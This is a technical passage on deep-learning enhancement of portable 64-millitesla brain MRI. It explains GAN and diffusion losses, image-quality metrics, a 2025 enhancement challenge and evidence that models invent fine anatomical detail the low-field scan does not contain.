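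Hyperfine has not published its networks' weights or training images, and its white paper and FDA summaries only outline the design. Outside researchers have had trouble separating the scanner's measurements from its processing, as Jordanova and colleagues did when they measured T2. Shimron and colleagues published the design of their unrolled network and trained it on public data, so another laboratory could rebuild it and check whether it erases lesions.

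Access to the raw k-space data would help even if the networks stayed secret. Lena and colleagues used such data from Swoop scanners for their T1 maps, so some research groups can get them. Hospitals normally work with the finished images, so a radiologist who doubts a faint spot can't check whether the raw data support it.

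## Turning low-field scans into images that look like 3 tesla

Because outside researchers rarely have the raw data, most enhancement models start from the finished 64-millitesla scan and compute the image a 3-tesla machine might have made of the same head. Doctors are used to reading 3-tesla images, and most analysis software is designed for them.

The models differ in their training data and objectives. The table lists the main types, although many systems combine them.

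| Type | Learns from | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded scans | High-field scans that software has made noisier and coarser | Getting back to the original scan |
| Paired scans | The same people on a portable and a 3-tesla scanner | Matching the 3-tesla scan, and often looking realistic too |
| Diffusion | Usually paired scans | Removing noise that software has added to the 3-tesla scan |
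| Single-scan fitting | The patient's own scan | An image that would give that scan again if degraded |

### Blurred averages and sharp guesses

In a simplified example, a row of 100 voxels runs from white matter, with a brightness of 100, into fluid, with a brightness of 0. The low-field scan narrows the border to two equally likely places, two voxels apart. The two voxels between them are either both 100 or both 0, and the model has exact values for the other 98.

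Suppose training penalises the squared difference from the 3-tesla scan, and the low-field scan leaves a border's position uncertain, so that two voxels are each equally likely to have a brightness of 0 or 100. If the model gives both voxels a brightness of c, the expected penalty per voxel is ½(100 − c)² + ½c², which is smallest at c = 50, where it equals 2,500. If the model instead picks one possible border and draws it sharply, the penalty per voxel is 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. The model therefore minimises the penalty by drawing a grey strip, which no patient has. In a real scan this happens at thousands of uncertain borders, so the image looks blurred.

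Many models use the absolute difference instead, which favours the median over the mean. In the example, every brightness from 0 to 100 then has the same expected penalty of 50. If one border had a 60% chance of being right, drawing that border sharply would give the lowest expected penalty, but it would be wrong in 40% of patients. Real voxels can take many values, so the median usually lies in the middle and the image still looks too smooth.

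A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the grey strip by training two networks together. The generator G turns a low-field scan x into an image G(x). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real 3-tesla scan. If y is the person's real 3-tesla scan and E is the average over the training set, a common version of the two losses is:

- Discriminator: −E[log D(y)] − E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]
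- Generator: −E[log D(G(x))] + λ E|y − G(x)|

Real scans don't contain grey strips at borders, so D soon gives such images a low probability of being real. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the generator's loss, while 0.5 adds 0.7, so drawing a sharp border lowers the loss. The second term of the loss keeps the output close to this person's brain, but it can't determine where a border lies if the scan doesn't show it. The finished model draws one of the two possible borders, and in half of patients it is the wrong one.

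Diffusion models draw a sample from the possible images. During training, software mixes the 3-tesla scan with random noise ε:

y_t = √ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so the scan gradually disappears into the noise. The network takes y_t and the low-field scan as input and learns to estimate the noise ε. To enhance a new scan, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. Starting from different noise can give a different image. In the example, about half of the runs would put the border in each of the two places, so repeated runs show that its position is uncertain, although the image from a single run looks as definite as the output of a GAN.

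### PSNR and SSIM

Developers usually score an enhanced image by its similarity to the same person's 3-tesla scan. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) over all voxels and on the highest possible brightness, M:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. In the row of 100 voxels, the grey strip has an MSE of 50 and a PSNR of 23 dB. The sharp guess has an average MSE of 100, which corresponds to 20 dB. In general, a random draw from the possible images has, on average, twice the squared error of their mean, so even a perfect diffusion model would score about 3 dB lower than a model that predicts the blurred mean perfectly. Researchers call this conflict the perception–distortion trade-off.

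The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. For windows x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σₓᵧ:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If an enhanced image has every structure in the right place but only half the contrast, its SSIM is about 0.8, so SSIM penalizes blurring more than PSNR does.

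Neither score is sensitive to small lesions. A lesion 6 millimetres wide touches at most 4,096 windows of 11 × 11 × 11 one-millimetre voxels, or about 0.3% of the windows in an average brain. Even if a model erased the lesion and SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all those windows, the average would drop by less than 0.003.

### Learning from degraded high-field scans

Public collections contain thousands of high-field scans, so the easiest way to get training pairs is to simulate the low-field scan in each pair. In image quality transfer, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this by reducing resolution at random and lowering the SNR of each tissue, then trained a network to reverse the degradation. In *HULFSynth*, Indrakanti, Trautmann and Simpson (2025) object that the simulator's SNR values, such as its default of 64.5 for white matter, are empirical and don't carry over to ultra-low field.

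A team that included the Leiden researcher Andrew Webb used the same idea for a 50-millitesla scanner. According to *MRI at low field*, a review of software for improving SNR, they trained a network to turn noisy 64 × 64 high-field images into clean 128 × 128 ones. The output has four times as many pixels as the input, so the network fills in three quarters of the k-space from what it learned in training. The review warns that this kind of training can also carry high-field contrast over into low-field images.

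*Denoising very low-field magnetic resonance images using native noise modeling* made the simulated noise more realistic by sampling noise from the empty corners of real low-field images and adding similar noise to high-field ones. The resulting network raised SNR by 19% in brain scans at 0.05 tesla, the same gain as averaging 1.4 times as many scans. But realistic noise doesn't reproduce the distortion and other artefacts of real portable scans, which is probably why the models that Laguna and colleagues trained on downsampled scans failed to carry over to real ones.

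LF-SynthSR, the network that made hippocampal volumes usable in the Massachusetts General Hospital patients, gets around this with randomised simulation. Its generator produces training images with a wide mix of properties, much as SynthSeg's does, and Iglesias and colleagues altered some of them to resemble stroke or bleeding. The target is always a sharp T1-weighted scan. In outline, the loss is:

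Loss = |I − Î| + λ [1 − Dice(S(Î), L)]

I is the real T1-weighted scan, Î is the enhancement network's version, and L is the correct label map. S is a segmentation network that the developers trained beforehand and froze. If S kept learning, it might adapt to blurred images, and the second term would no longer train the enhancement network to sharpen them.

The second term changes which output scores best in the two-border example. A segmentation network has to label each voxel as tissue or fluid, so a grey strip risks being mislabelled, and a clear border in the more likely place scores better. This makes LF-SynthSR well suited to volumetry, but the term does less to preserve a lesion that has no label in L, because S does not segment it.

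### Learning from paired scans

Pairs of real scans include every defect of the portable scanner, even those nobody knows how to simulate. But these pairs are scarce, and the two images never line up perfectly. If the alignment is off by a millimetre or two in varying directions, a border that is clear in the low-field scan will appear in different places in the training targets. The network then learns to blur the border or place it by guesswork.

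LoHiResGAN comes from a group at Monash University in Australia. *Improving portable low-field MRI image quality through image-to-image translation* (2023) describes training it on paired T1- and T2-weighted scans and compares it with other translation networks. In the group's own volunteers, average volumes from its images came very close to those from 3 tesla, but it may be sensitive to how a user prepares the scan. When Indrakanti and colleagues ran it on ten people from a public Leiden dataset, its SSIM was only 0.16, against 0.81 for simple interpolation. They had removed the skull from the images, and LoHiResGAN added one back. The comparison is harsh because the inputs also weren't aligned to the 3-tesla scans, as they had been in the original study.

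LowGAN is the main attempt to enhance scans for a particular disease. Lucas and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published it in *Radiology* in April 2025, with support from Hyperfine through a research agreement. AuntMinnie's *AI produces synthetic 3T MR images from portable scans* reports that the team developed the network on 50 patients who had T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans on a Swoop and a 3-tesla Siemens scanner on the same day. They then tested it on 13 others, nine with MS and four without.

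| Measure | Raw 64 mT | LowGAN | 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM with 3 T, FLAIR | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Dice with 3 T, white-matter lesions | 0.28 | 0.32 | – |
| Cerebral cortex volume (cm³) | – | 483.6 | 482.1 |

The lesion result is statistically significant but small, and the outlines still overlap poorly. Part of the gain may come from removing false lesions, since LowGAN suppressed the bright veins that software often mislabels as lesions. The cortex volumes agree very well on average, but averages don't show how large the errors were for individual patients.

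Hall (2025) reports in *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Field MRI for Multiple Sclerosis Assessment?* that SSIM did not improve on T2-weighted images. He also lists the limits that Lucas and colleagues gave: the dataset was small, the model may not work on other scanner combinations, and it can't show lesions or diagnostic detail beyond what the 64-millitesla images contain. The last limit implies that the model won't invent lesions, but an adversarial loss doesn't guarantee that. Four people without MS are too few to test it, because even if LowGAN drew no false lesions in any of them, it could still draw them in about half of patients.

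More measurements of the same person leave less for the network to fill in. Baljer and colleagues (2025) built a multi-orientation U-Net that merges thick-slice scans taken in different directions into one sharp image, for children's scans in low- and middle-income countries. Combining three directions cuts the share of k-space missing for 1.6-millimetre cubes from 68% to the 31% mentioned earlier, but the examination takes longer.

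### The ULF-EnC challenge

In 2025 the Monash group ran a public competition, the Ultra-Low-Field MRI Image Enhancement Challenge (ULF-EnC). Entrants got paired scans of 50 people, each with T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images from a 64-millitesla Swoop and a 3-tesla Siemens scanner. They could not use any other data. The organisers scored entries on hidden test scans with this formula:

Score = 0.7 SSIM + 0.1 (PSNR / 32) + 0.1 (1 − MAE) + 0.1 (1 − NMSE)

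MAE is the mean absolute error, and NMSE is the squared error divided by the total squared brightness of the 3-tesla scan. *Augment to Augment* (Zimmermann, 2025) describes the entry that came fourth out of 26 submissions from 18 teams, with a score of 0.779. Its test SSIM was 0.714 and its PSNR was 29.84 dB.

In *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning*, Grover, Phair and colleagues (2026) took a different approach and got nearly the same result. The table compares the two entries on the public validation scans, and its last column gives their scores under the official formula.

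| Entry and area scored | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | MAE | NMSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann, whole image | 0.823 | 23.02 | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.838 |
| Grover and colleagues, whole image | 0.832 | 23.37 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.846 |
| Zimmermann, masked | 0.715 | 30.01 | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.772 |
| Grover and colleagues, masked | 0.711 | 30.42 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.772 |

Masking out the background changes the PSNR of identical images by 7 dB, far more than the improvement most papers claim for a new method. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the teams prepared and masked the scans in the same way.

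**Augmentation.** Zimmermann had data from only 50 people, so most of the effort went into varying it. The network, a 3D U-Net, took all three low-field scans as input at once. It also trained on two extra tasks that needed only the 3-tesla scans: producing a missing type of scan from the other two, and restoring images that software had blurred and made noisy. Zimmermann also applied random rotations, bends, contrast changes and noise to the training images. The table shows the SSIM after removing parts of the method.

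| Version | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.82 |
| No adversarial loss | 0.80 |
| No extra tasks | 0.79 |
| Only rotations, shifts and flips | 0.76 |
| 2D slices instead of 3D volumes | 0.72 |
| No augmentation | 0.68 |

These figures come from only two people, whom Zimmermann kept out of training. The drop from 0.82 to 0.68 is probably real, but a difference of 0.02 could easily reverse in two other people. Zimmermann also found that many of the challenge's scan pairs were poorly aligned, and used all three scan types together partly for that reason.

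**Tuning to the metric.** Grover and colleagues trained two adversarial networks and averaged their outputs, which raised the masked PSNR from about 29.6 to 30.4 dB. This is expected from the two-border example, where averaging two sharp guesses gives the grey strip.

They also found that the score rewarded models for filling in parts of the head outside the brain. The Swoop's coil picks up little signal from the nose and mouth, but the 3-tesla reference shows both. A model that filled these areas with a smooth guess scored better than one that left them empty. In several cases, a model that produced a sharper and more plausible brain had a lower PSNR than a blurrier one that filled in the face. Their own networks drew noses that were missing from the low-field scans. They recommend scoring only the brain and adding practical tests, such as whether segmentation software finds the right volumes.

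Part of this pressure may have come from their own training. The formula in their paper omits the division by 32, so one decibel of PSNR counts for as much as 0.14 of SSIM, about 32 times too much. They included the negative of the score in the loss for one of the networks. If the code matched the printed formula, training pushed that network strongly towards a high PSNR, and so towards the average answer.

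### Diffusion models on real low-field scans

Zimmermann also tried a diffusion model in the challenge. It produced several different 3-tesla versions of one scan, which made the uncertainty visible, but its scores weren't competitive. He suspects that it needed more training data, although the 3 dB penalty for sampling would have lowered its scores anyway. The Monash group has also developed a diffusion model for portable scans, which Islam, Dayarathna and colleagues (2026) describe in *SynPoC*.

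*Cyclic Self-Supervised Diffusion for Ultra Low-field to High-field MRI Synthesis* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces CSS-Diff, which adds a check against invented structures. A second network, F, turns the enhanced image G(x) back into a low-field one, and training penalises the difference from the original scan x, |F(G(x)) − x|. The group argues that this suppresses invented detail, which assumes that any such detail would change F's output. That holds for a false lesion large enough to show at 64 millitesla, but finer invented detail can vanish when F blurs the image again, and it then goes unpenalised.

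The group tested CSS-Diff on three sets of paired scans. It had trained the model on part of the Monash and Leiden sets but on none of the King's College London set, which has two Swoop sessions per volunteer.

| Test set | PSNR, raw scan | PSNR, CSS-Diff | SSIM, raw scan | SSIM, CSS-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash, partly used in training | 21.12 | 31.80 | 0.731 | 0.943 |
| Leiden, partly used in training | 21.16 | 31.96 | 0.736 | 0.948 |
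| King's, same day | 22.90 | 26.97 | 0.729 | 0.785 |
| King's, within 36 days | 23.32 | 27.25 | 0.757 | 0.807 |

On the new scans, the gain in PSNR fell from almost 11 dB to about 4, and the gain in SSIM from 0.21 to about 0.05. A hospital whose patients were not in the training data should expect gains no larger than the lower figures. CSS-Diff's lead over Pix2Pix, a paired adversarial method from 2017, was less than 1 dB on the new scans. MRI physicists gave the enhanced images higher marks than raw scans for noise and contrast, but lower marks for artefacts (4.33 against 4.72 out of 5), probably because the model added speckle.

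*UniField++* is the newest system with results on real 64-millitesla scans. It uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that also turns noise into an image in steps. Radiologists compared enhanced images with real high-field ones and marked errors, and the team used their notes to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. For each new scan, this model outputs three brain regions where errors are likely, with suggestions for handling them, and the enhancement network then processes those regions repeatedly. The team trained the system on several pairs of field strengths at once, including enhancement from 3 to 7 tesla.

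The next table shows its results for T1-weighted scans and those of two older methods that the team ran on the same test scans. LPIPS measures how different two images are, using a network trained on ordinary photographs. Lower is better, and LPIPS penalises blur more than PSNR does.

| Model | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-orientation U-Net | 18.98 | 0.529 | 0.278 |
| LowGAN | 18.03 | 0.666 | 0.195 |
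| UniField++, 1 step | 20.95 | 0.783 | 0.200 |
| UniField++, 5 steps | 20.53 | 0.776 | 0.171 |
| UniField++, 50 steps | 19.87 | 0.763 | 0.158 |

With one step, the model has to go straight from pure noise to a finished image, so it returns something close to the average. With more steps, it can settle on one sharp candidate. Going from 1 step to 50 improved LPIPS by about a fifth but lowered PSNR by 1.1 dB. This is the trade-off from the two-border example, seen in practice. The two older methods differ in the same way. The U-Net's images were too smooth but had a higher PSNR than LowGAN's, which had more texture but also noise and checkerboard patterns. The test probably underestimates the U-Net, because Baljer and colleagues designed it for children and at least some of the test scans came from adults.

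UniField++ lost most of its lead when the team tested every method on unfamiliar data, 50-millitesla scans of 30 patients from Beijing Tiantan Hospital. On T1-weighted images, UniField++ reached 20.80 dB at best, while FlashVSR, a model for sharpening video, reached 20.88. UniField++ was ahead by about 0.4 dB on T2-weighted images and behind by 0.3 dB on FLAIR.

### Fitting a single scan

HULFSynth needs no training set. Indrakanti and colleagues start from a simple model of how a high-field image X turns into a low-field image Y:

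Y = Σₜ mₜ · ↓[(X · Sₜ) ∗ K] + noise

The sum runs over white matter, grey matter and fluid. Sₜ marks the voxels that belong to tissue t, K is a blur, ↓ reduces the resolution and mₜ sets how much of its brightness the tissue keeps at low field. For each patient, a small network learns to return a brightness and a tissue type for any position in the head. Training adjusts the network until its image, once put through the formula, matches the patient's real scan. This training took about 11 minutes per 64-millitesla scan.

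In the ten people from Leiden, the contrast between white and grey matter rose from 1.59 with simple interpolation to 3.96 with HULFSynth, while SSIM fell slightly from 0.81 to 0.77. The group calls the method free of hallucination because it relies only on the observed scan. It can't copy anatomy from other people, but its high-field tissue values came from another dataset, and its contrast depends on an older program, FAST, labelling the tissues correctly on the low-field scan. If FAST labels a grey-matter voxel as white matter, HULFSynth brightens it, and the mistake appears as a clear border.

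Indrakanti and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving HULFSynth labels from each person's 3-tesla scan instead. SSIM rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and the Dice score of HULFSynth's tissue maps rose from 0.67 to 0.79. These labels aren't available in practice, because a patient who already had a 3-tesla scan would not need an enhanced low-field one.

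## Detail recovered from the scan and detail invented by the model

An enhanced scan may show a thin fold of cortex or a small bright spot that nobody could see in the 64-millitesla original. A reader can't tell from the sharpness of that detail whether the model recovered it from faint traces in the original or invented it.

Researchers raised this problem years ago for other kinds of medical image. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) examined networks that learn to make their output resemble a target set of images, as a GAN does. If that set includes too many or too few sick people, the network can add disease to an image or remove it, so the paper advised doctors not to interpret such images directly. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Vegard Antun and colleagues, 2019) reported that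 learned reconstruction is typically unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the image. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) then defined invented detail mathematically.

### What counts as invented detail

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) sets three conditions for calling image content a hallucination. The software must have introduced the content or strongly amplified it, the content must look like meaningful structure rather than random noise, and it must fail to match the true object in a way that the measurements support. Blur, missing texture and small errors in brightness also make an image worse, but they don't meet these conditions.

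| Error | Cause | Possible appearance in healthy white matter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random voltages from the coil and the body | Grain that changes with every scan |
| Blur | Large voxels, signal decay or a model that averages | Soft borders with neighbouring tissue |
| Artefact | Motion, interference or an uneven field | Stripes, ghosts or shifted borders |
| Invented detail | A prior that doesn't fit this person | A small, sharp spot that looks like a lesion |

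A model also invents detail when it removes a real structure, for example by replacing a lesion with normal white matter. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the FDA, 2026) counts both additions and removals. Doctors can often recognise ordinary artefacts by eye, but these errors look like anatomy. In one CT scan, a network drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, and the mistake became clear only next to the reference image.

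Bhadra and colleagues split every image into two parts:

θ = θ_meas + θ_null

The true image θ consists of θ_meas, which the measurements determine reliably, and θ_null, which they miss or record too weakly to use. Any reconstruction has to fill in θ_null from a prior, and θ̂_null is its estimate. The hallucination map is the error in that estimate, θ̂_null − θ_null, except that the map is zero wherever the reconstruction added nothing.

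The scanner in the earlier example measures only the sum of two neighbouring voxels. If the sum is 10, θ_meas is (5, 5). A patient whose true values are 9 and 1 has a null part of (4, −4). A reconstruction of (2, 8) has a null part of (−3, 3), so its map is (−7, 7), and the image shows the border with its bright and dark sides swapped. A smooth reconstruction of (5, 5) is also wrong, but its map is zero because it added nothing, so the definition does not class blur as invention.

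The group also did not class false structure caused by errors in the data as a hallucination. In its simulated scans, phase errors put the same false structure into the images from three different reconstruction methods, and no prior had caused it.

A prior can also be right. A reconstruction of (9, 1) has a map of zero, although the scanner never recorded which voxel was brighter. Without a 3-tesla scan, a reader can't tell this correct guess from a wrong one. Grover and colleagues use "hallucination" for anatomy that does not exist and that nobody could infer from the low-field scan. The noses their networks drew are hard to classify, because every patient has a nose but the scan contained almost nothing about its shape.

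### Two people with the same low-field scan

Suppose two people have identical 64-millitesla scans, but one of them has a small lesion that shows only at 3 tesla. A deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, produces the same enhanced image for both. That image either shows a lesion that one person doesn't have or misses the lesion that the other does. More training can't fix this, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two people.

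A diffusion model can produce different images on different runs, but that doesn't solve the problem. The table shows the expected errors per 100 people with this scan, assuming 5 of them have the lesion.

| What the model draws | Lesions missed | False lesions | Chance that a drawn lesion is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never a lesion | 5 | 0 | – |
| Always a lesion | 0 | 95 | 5% |
| A lesion in a random 5% of runs | 4.75 | 4.75 | 5% |

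Of patients with this scan, 5% have a lesion. A lesion in the enhanced image has the same 5% chance of being real, so the doctor learns nothing new from it. A model that never draws a lesion makes the fewest errors, but it misses every patient who has one.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. The proof uses the distance d between the two most different realistic images that could have produced a given scan, allowing for noise. Any output is at least d/2 from one of these two images, because its distances to them add up to at least d. A model that produces realistic images, fits the measurements and varies little between runs will therefore add false details of up to about d/2 in size for some patients, whatever its design.

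Under the same theory, if an output is realistic and fits the measurements, its false details can't be larger than d, so the model can't have invented a large tumour that the scan would have shown. But most enhancement models work on the finished image and don't guarantee that their output fits the measurements. Making d smaller requires better measurements, such as more scan directions or the repeated scans that made one woman's MS lesion visible in the study by Arnold and colleagues.

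Because of noise, no two real scans are identical, and a network could learn to use the tiny differences between them. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) explains why this backfires. Suppose a lesion changes the 3-tesla scan by 100 units and the low-field scan by 1. To reconstruct both a person with the lesion and a person without it correctly, the network has to amplify that difference 100-fold. One unit of noise in the same pattern would then make a false lesion appear in a third person's image. In the paper's MRI example, random noise could make a network draw a false dark area, even when the group tried only one noise pattern.

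A network can also remove real detail. In one test, researchers added a bird to an image and gave it to a network that had learned from images of ellipses. The network washed out the bird and distorted a nearby ellipse. A type of lesion missing from the training scans could disappear in a similar way.

Invented detail appears in real scans as well as simulations. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning reconstruction, in which 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artefacts. In two patients, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations showed no lesions there. Some of the artefacts may come from the faster scanning rather than the network.

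### An argument in three premises

The thought experiment shows only that invention can happen. Its importance for real portable scans depends on three premises:

1. An enhanced image contains no more information about the person than the scan that went into the model. Everything else comes from the prior.
2. Real 64-millitesla scans contain person-specific structure only down to a certain scale, which researchers can measure.
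3. Enhancement models draw structure finer than that scale.

If all three hold, the finest detail in an enhanced image is evidence about the person only when the model inferred it from coarser structure that the scanner recorded.

The first premise is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality:

I(person; output) ≤ I(person; scan)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Software can make information easier to see, for example by removing noise, but it can't add any. The model's weights contain information about the people in the training data, not about a new patient. The inequality assumes that the model receives no other data about the patient, so an older 3-tesla scan of the same person would raise the limit.

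Kc and colleagues simulated faster MRI of four brains by discarding part of k-space, then divided the images into 196 patches and flagged those that matched the full scan poorly. Plain reconstruction gave 2 flagged patches with nearly all the data, 22 with half and 60 with a third. A U-Net reduced the 60 to 43, so its prior helped, but that was still about twice as many as plain reconstruction gave with half the data. Four brains are too few to establish a general rate.

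### How fine the low-field scans go

The resolution limits quoted earlier for 64-millitesla scans are the test of the second premise. Khole and colleagues published them in a preprint of September 2026, using public sets of paired scans from Leiden and King's College London. For each person, they proceeded as follows:

1. They aligned the 64-millitesla scan with the 3-tesla scan by shifting and rotating it. They did not allow any warping, because a flexible warp could create agreement that the scanners had not recorded.
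2. They converted both scans to k-space and sorted the stripes by width into groups called shells.
3. In each shell, they calculated the Fourier shell correlation (FSC).
4. They took as the limit the stripe width at which the correlation fell below a threshold and stayed there for two shells.

If X and Y are the two scans in k-space and the sums run over all stripes q in one shell, the correlation is:

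FSC = Re Σ X(q)Y\*(q) / √(Σ|X(q)|² · Σ|Y(q)|²)

The star marks the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the two scans have the same stripes in the same places, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The threshold is the half-bit criterion, the correlation at which two images share about half a bit of information per stripe pattern. This correlation is about 0.17 for shells with many stripe patterns.

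| Paired scans | People | Limit (half-pitch) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden, T1-weighted | 8 | 3.16 mm | 2.46–3.61 mm |
| Leiden, T2-weighted | 10 | 3.19 mm | 1.90–3.67 mm |
| King's, T1-weighted | 11 | 4.81 mm | 3.91–9.38 mm |

The Leiden T1-weighted scans had voxels 1.6 millimetres wide within each slice, but their in-plane resolution limit was 3.07 millimetres, so they were less detailed than the voxel size implies. The T2-weighted scans had a similar limit, which suggests that it comes from the scanner rather than the choice of contrast.

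The Leiden results are more reliable than the King's result. When the group removed detail below a known scale from test images, the method recovered that scale to within 7.5% for half-pitches between 1.5 and 3 millimetres. The group tested the method only up to about 3.5 millimetres, well below the King's result. The choice of alignment also makes the King's result less reliable. The group calculated it with one alignment but used another for the King's volunteers in later tests. With the second alignment, the limit for the whole King's set came out at 79 millimetres, about half the width of a head, which can't be right.

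Some structure finer than these whole-brain averages remains detectable. By a more lenient test described below, one Leiden volunteer's raw scan matched their own 3-tesla scan at 2.5 millimetres, compared with 3.45 millimetres by FSC. The group thinks high-contrast edges account for this. A bright lesion might also remain visible even if it is smaller than the average limit. Other sequences or newer software will have different limits, which the group proposes measuring with its method.

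### Simulated scans keep too much detail

Khole and colleagues degraded the Leiden 3-tesla scans to test how well artificially degraded high-field scans imitate those of a portable scanner. They discarded all k-space data beyond the range of the low-field voxels and added noise until the SNR matched that of the real scans. The degraded scans still shared detail with the originals down to about 2.0 millimetres, 1.16 millimetres finer than the limit for the real 64-millitesla scans. With two other common methods, both based on blurring or resampling, the differences were 0.92 and 0.94 millimetres.

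Misalignment can't easily explain the gap, because shifting a scan by a millimetre moved the limit by only 0.24 millimetres. Contrast could explain part of it, since a degraded 3-tesla scan keeps its 3-tesla contrast. Giving the simulated scans the tissue brightness of the real low-field ones narrowed the gap to 0.91 millimetres, but it remained in all eight people.

A model trained on these simulated pairs learns to sharpen real person-specific structure between about 2 and 3.2 millimetres. A real portable scan contains little information about the person in that range, but the model will still add detail there. A test on simulated pairs would count that detail as recovered, so it wouldn't reveal the problem to developers. Models trained with widely randomised simulation, such as LF-SynthSR, may have less of this problem because some of their training images are coarser than real scans.

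### The stranger test

The third premise is the easiest to confirm. Khole and colleagues trained 24 versions of five networks, including GANs, a transformer and diffusion models, on real pairs of scans. Every version produced detail with an apparent half-pitch between about 0.5 and 1.9 millimetres, finer than the input's limit of 3.16 millimetres. These values are rough because the sharpness measure failed two of the group's own checks, but they are all well below that limit.

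A model can sometimes correctly infer fine detail that the scan didn't capture from coarser anatomy. Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and gave it simulated scans with only a third of k-space. On new adult images, it recovered fine structures that two methods without training data smoothed away. On children's scans from an epilepsy study, made on other machines, it lost this advantage and produced false structures.

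FSC can't detect such inference, because it compares only stripes of the same width. Khole and colleagues therefore devised a second test. They split the enhanced image into 13 overlapping bands, from coarse to fine, and correlated each band with the same band of the person's own 3-tesla scan and of a stranger's. All brains are somewhat alike, so even the stranger's scan may match a little. If a model has correctly inferred a person's fine anatomy, its image should match that person better than the stranger. They considered the match lost at the coarsest band where the person's own correlation was no more than 0.05 above the stranger's, provided the same was true in the next band.

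They applied the test to a diffusion model, with 50 output images per person, and to the public version of SynthSR. The diffusion model was trained on data from eight people in the Leiden set and 21 in the King's set, and tested on two other people from each set. The table gives the half-pitch at which the match was lost, so smaller numbers are better. A value of 12, the coarsest the test can report, means there was no person-specific match at any reportable scale.

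| Test case | Raw 64 mT scan | Diffusion model | SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden A | 2.5 mm | 8 mm | 6 mm |
| Leiden B | 6 mm | 12 mm | 12 mm |
| King's A | 3 mm | 3 mm | 3 mm |
| King's B | 8 mm | 6 mm | 5 mm |

In all four people, the fine detail from the diffusion model matched a stranger's anatomy about as well as that of the person scanned. In the two Leiden cases, the model also lost structure that the scanner had measured. For Leiden A, the model's output matched the 3-tesla scan less closely than the raw low-field scan did at every scale from 16 to 4 millimetres. In the King's cases, the model kept the coarse anatomy, including the ventricles, and invented only finer detail.

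King's B seems to show an improvement over the raw scan. But removing noise can make coarse structure easier to match without adding information, and the diffusion model gained only one band. SynthSR's figure of 5 millimetres came from a negative correlation with the stranger, and it rose to 8 millimetres when the group set negative values to zero.

The test can recognise real recovery. When the group gave it a degraded copy of the person's own 3-tesla scan, it found a match down to 1.25 millimetres for the King's cases and at every scale for the Leiden cases. The main results also held up when the group changed its choices:

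- Halving or doubling the 0.05 threshold moved the results by at most one band, with one exception (Leiden A, from 8 to 5 millimetres for the diffusion model).
- Other strangers gave ranges that included the original results. For example, the diffusion model's result for Leiden A fell between 4 and 8 millimetres.
- Shifting the true scan by a millimetre within the slice, or by one slice, still left it strongly correlated with itself at the scales where the models lost the match. Below about 1.5 millimetres, a shift of one millimetre is enough to spoil the comparison, so the test can't say much about the very finest detail.

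The small number of people is a more serious limitation. Only Leiden A and King's A passed all the group's checks on the input scans, and King's A passed only because the group compared values from two different alignments. Leiden B's raw scan matched the stranger's scan almost as well as its own 3-tesla scan, so poor alignment could explain that result. The group could not run the test on 20 of the 24 networks, mostly because the scans didn't align well enough.

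The test also can't show that every model must fail. A network trained on eight subjects has little chance to learn how fine anatomy follows from coarse anatomy, and one trained on thousands might do better. But it would learn relationships that hold for most people, so it still couldn't recover a small lesion that leaves no trace in the coarse anatomy.

The study used the public SynthSR rather than LF-SynthSR, the version for portable scanners, because LF-SynthSR needs an aligned T2-weighted scan, which these volunteers lacked. The results do not contradict the volume studies because, as Khole and colleagues point out, volumetry works at coarse scales, where the scans do contain information about the person. A hippocampal volume from an enhanced scan can therefore be useful even if the model invented the fine folds of the cortex in the same image.

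### Why the usual scores and uncertainty maps miss it

PSNR and SSIM don't measure whether an image matches the 3-tesla scan in ways specific to the person, and an image can get a good part of the score from typical anatomy. In the four test cases, the average of the diffusion model's outputs had a PSNR within 1.4 dB of the raw scan's, so the score barely separated an image with invented detail from one without it. The diffusion images scored as well as or better than the raw scans on LPIPS, which favors realistic texture, in all four people, including the two Leiden cases where the model had lost measured structure.

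A model can score higher on image quality and still produce more detail that may be invented. Kc and colleagues compared two GANs that sharpen CT images, using 188 test images divided into 12,032 patches. The newer GAN had higher PSNR and SSIM, but their detection method flagged 901 of its patches as suspicious, compared with 787 for the older one. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

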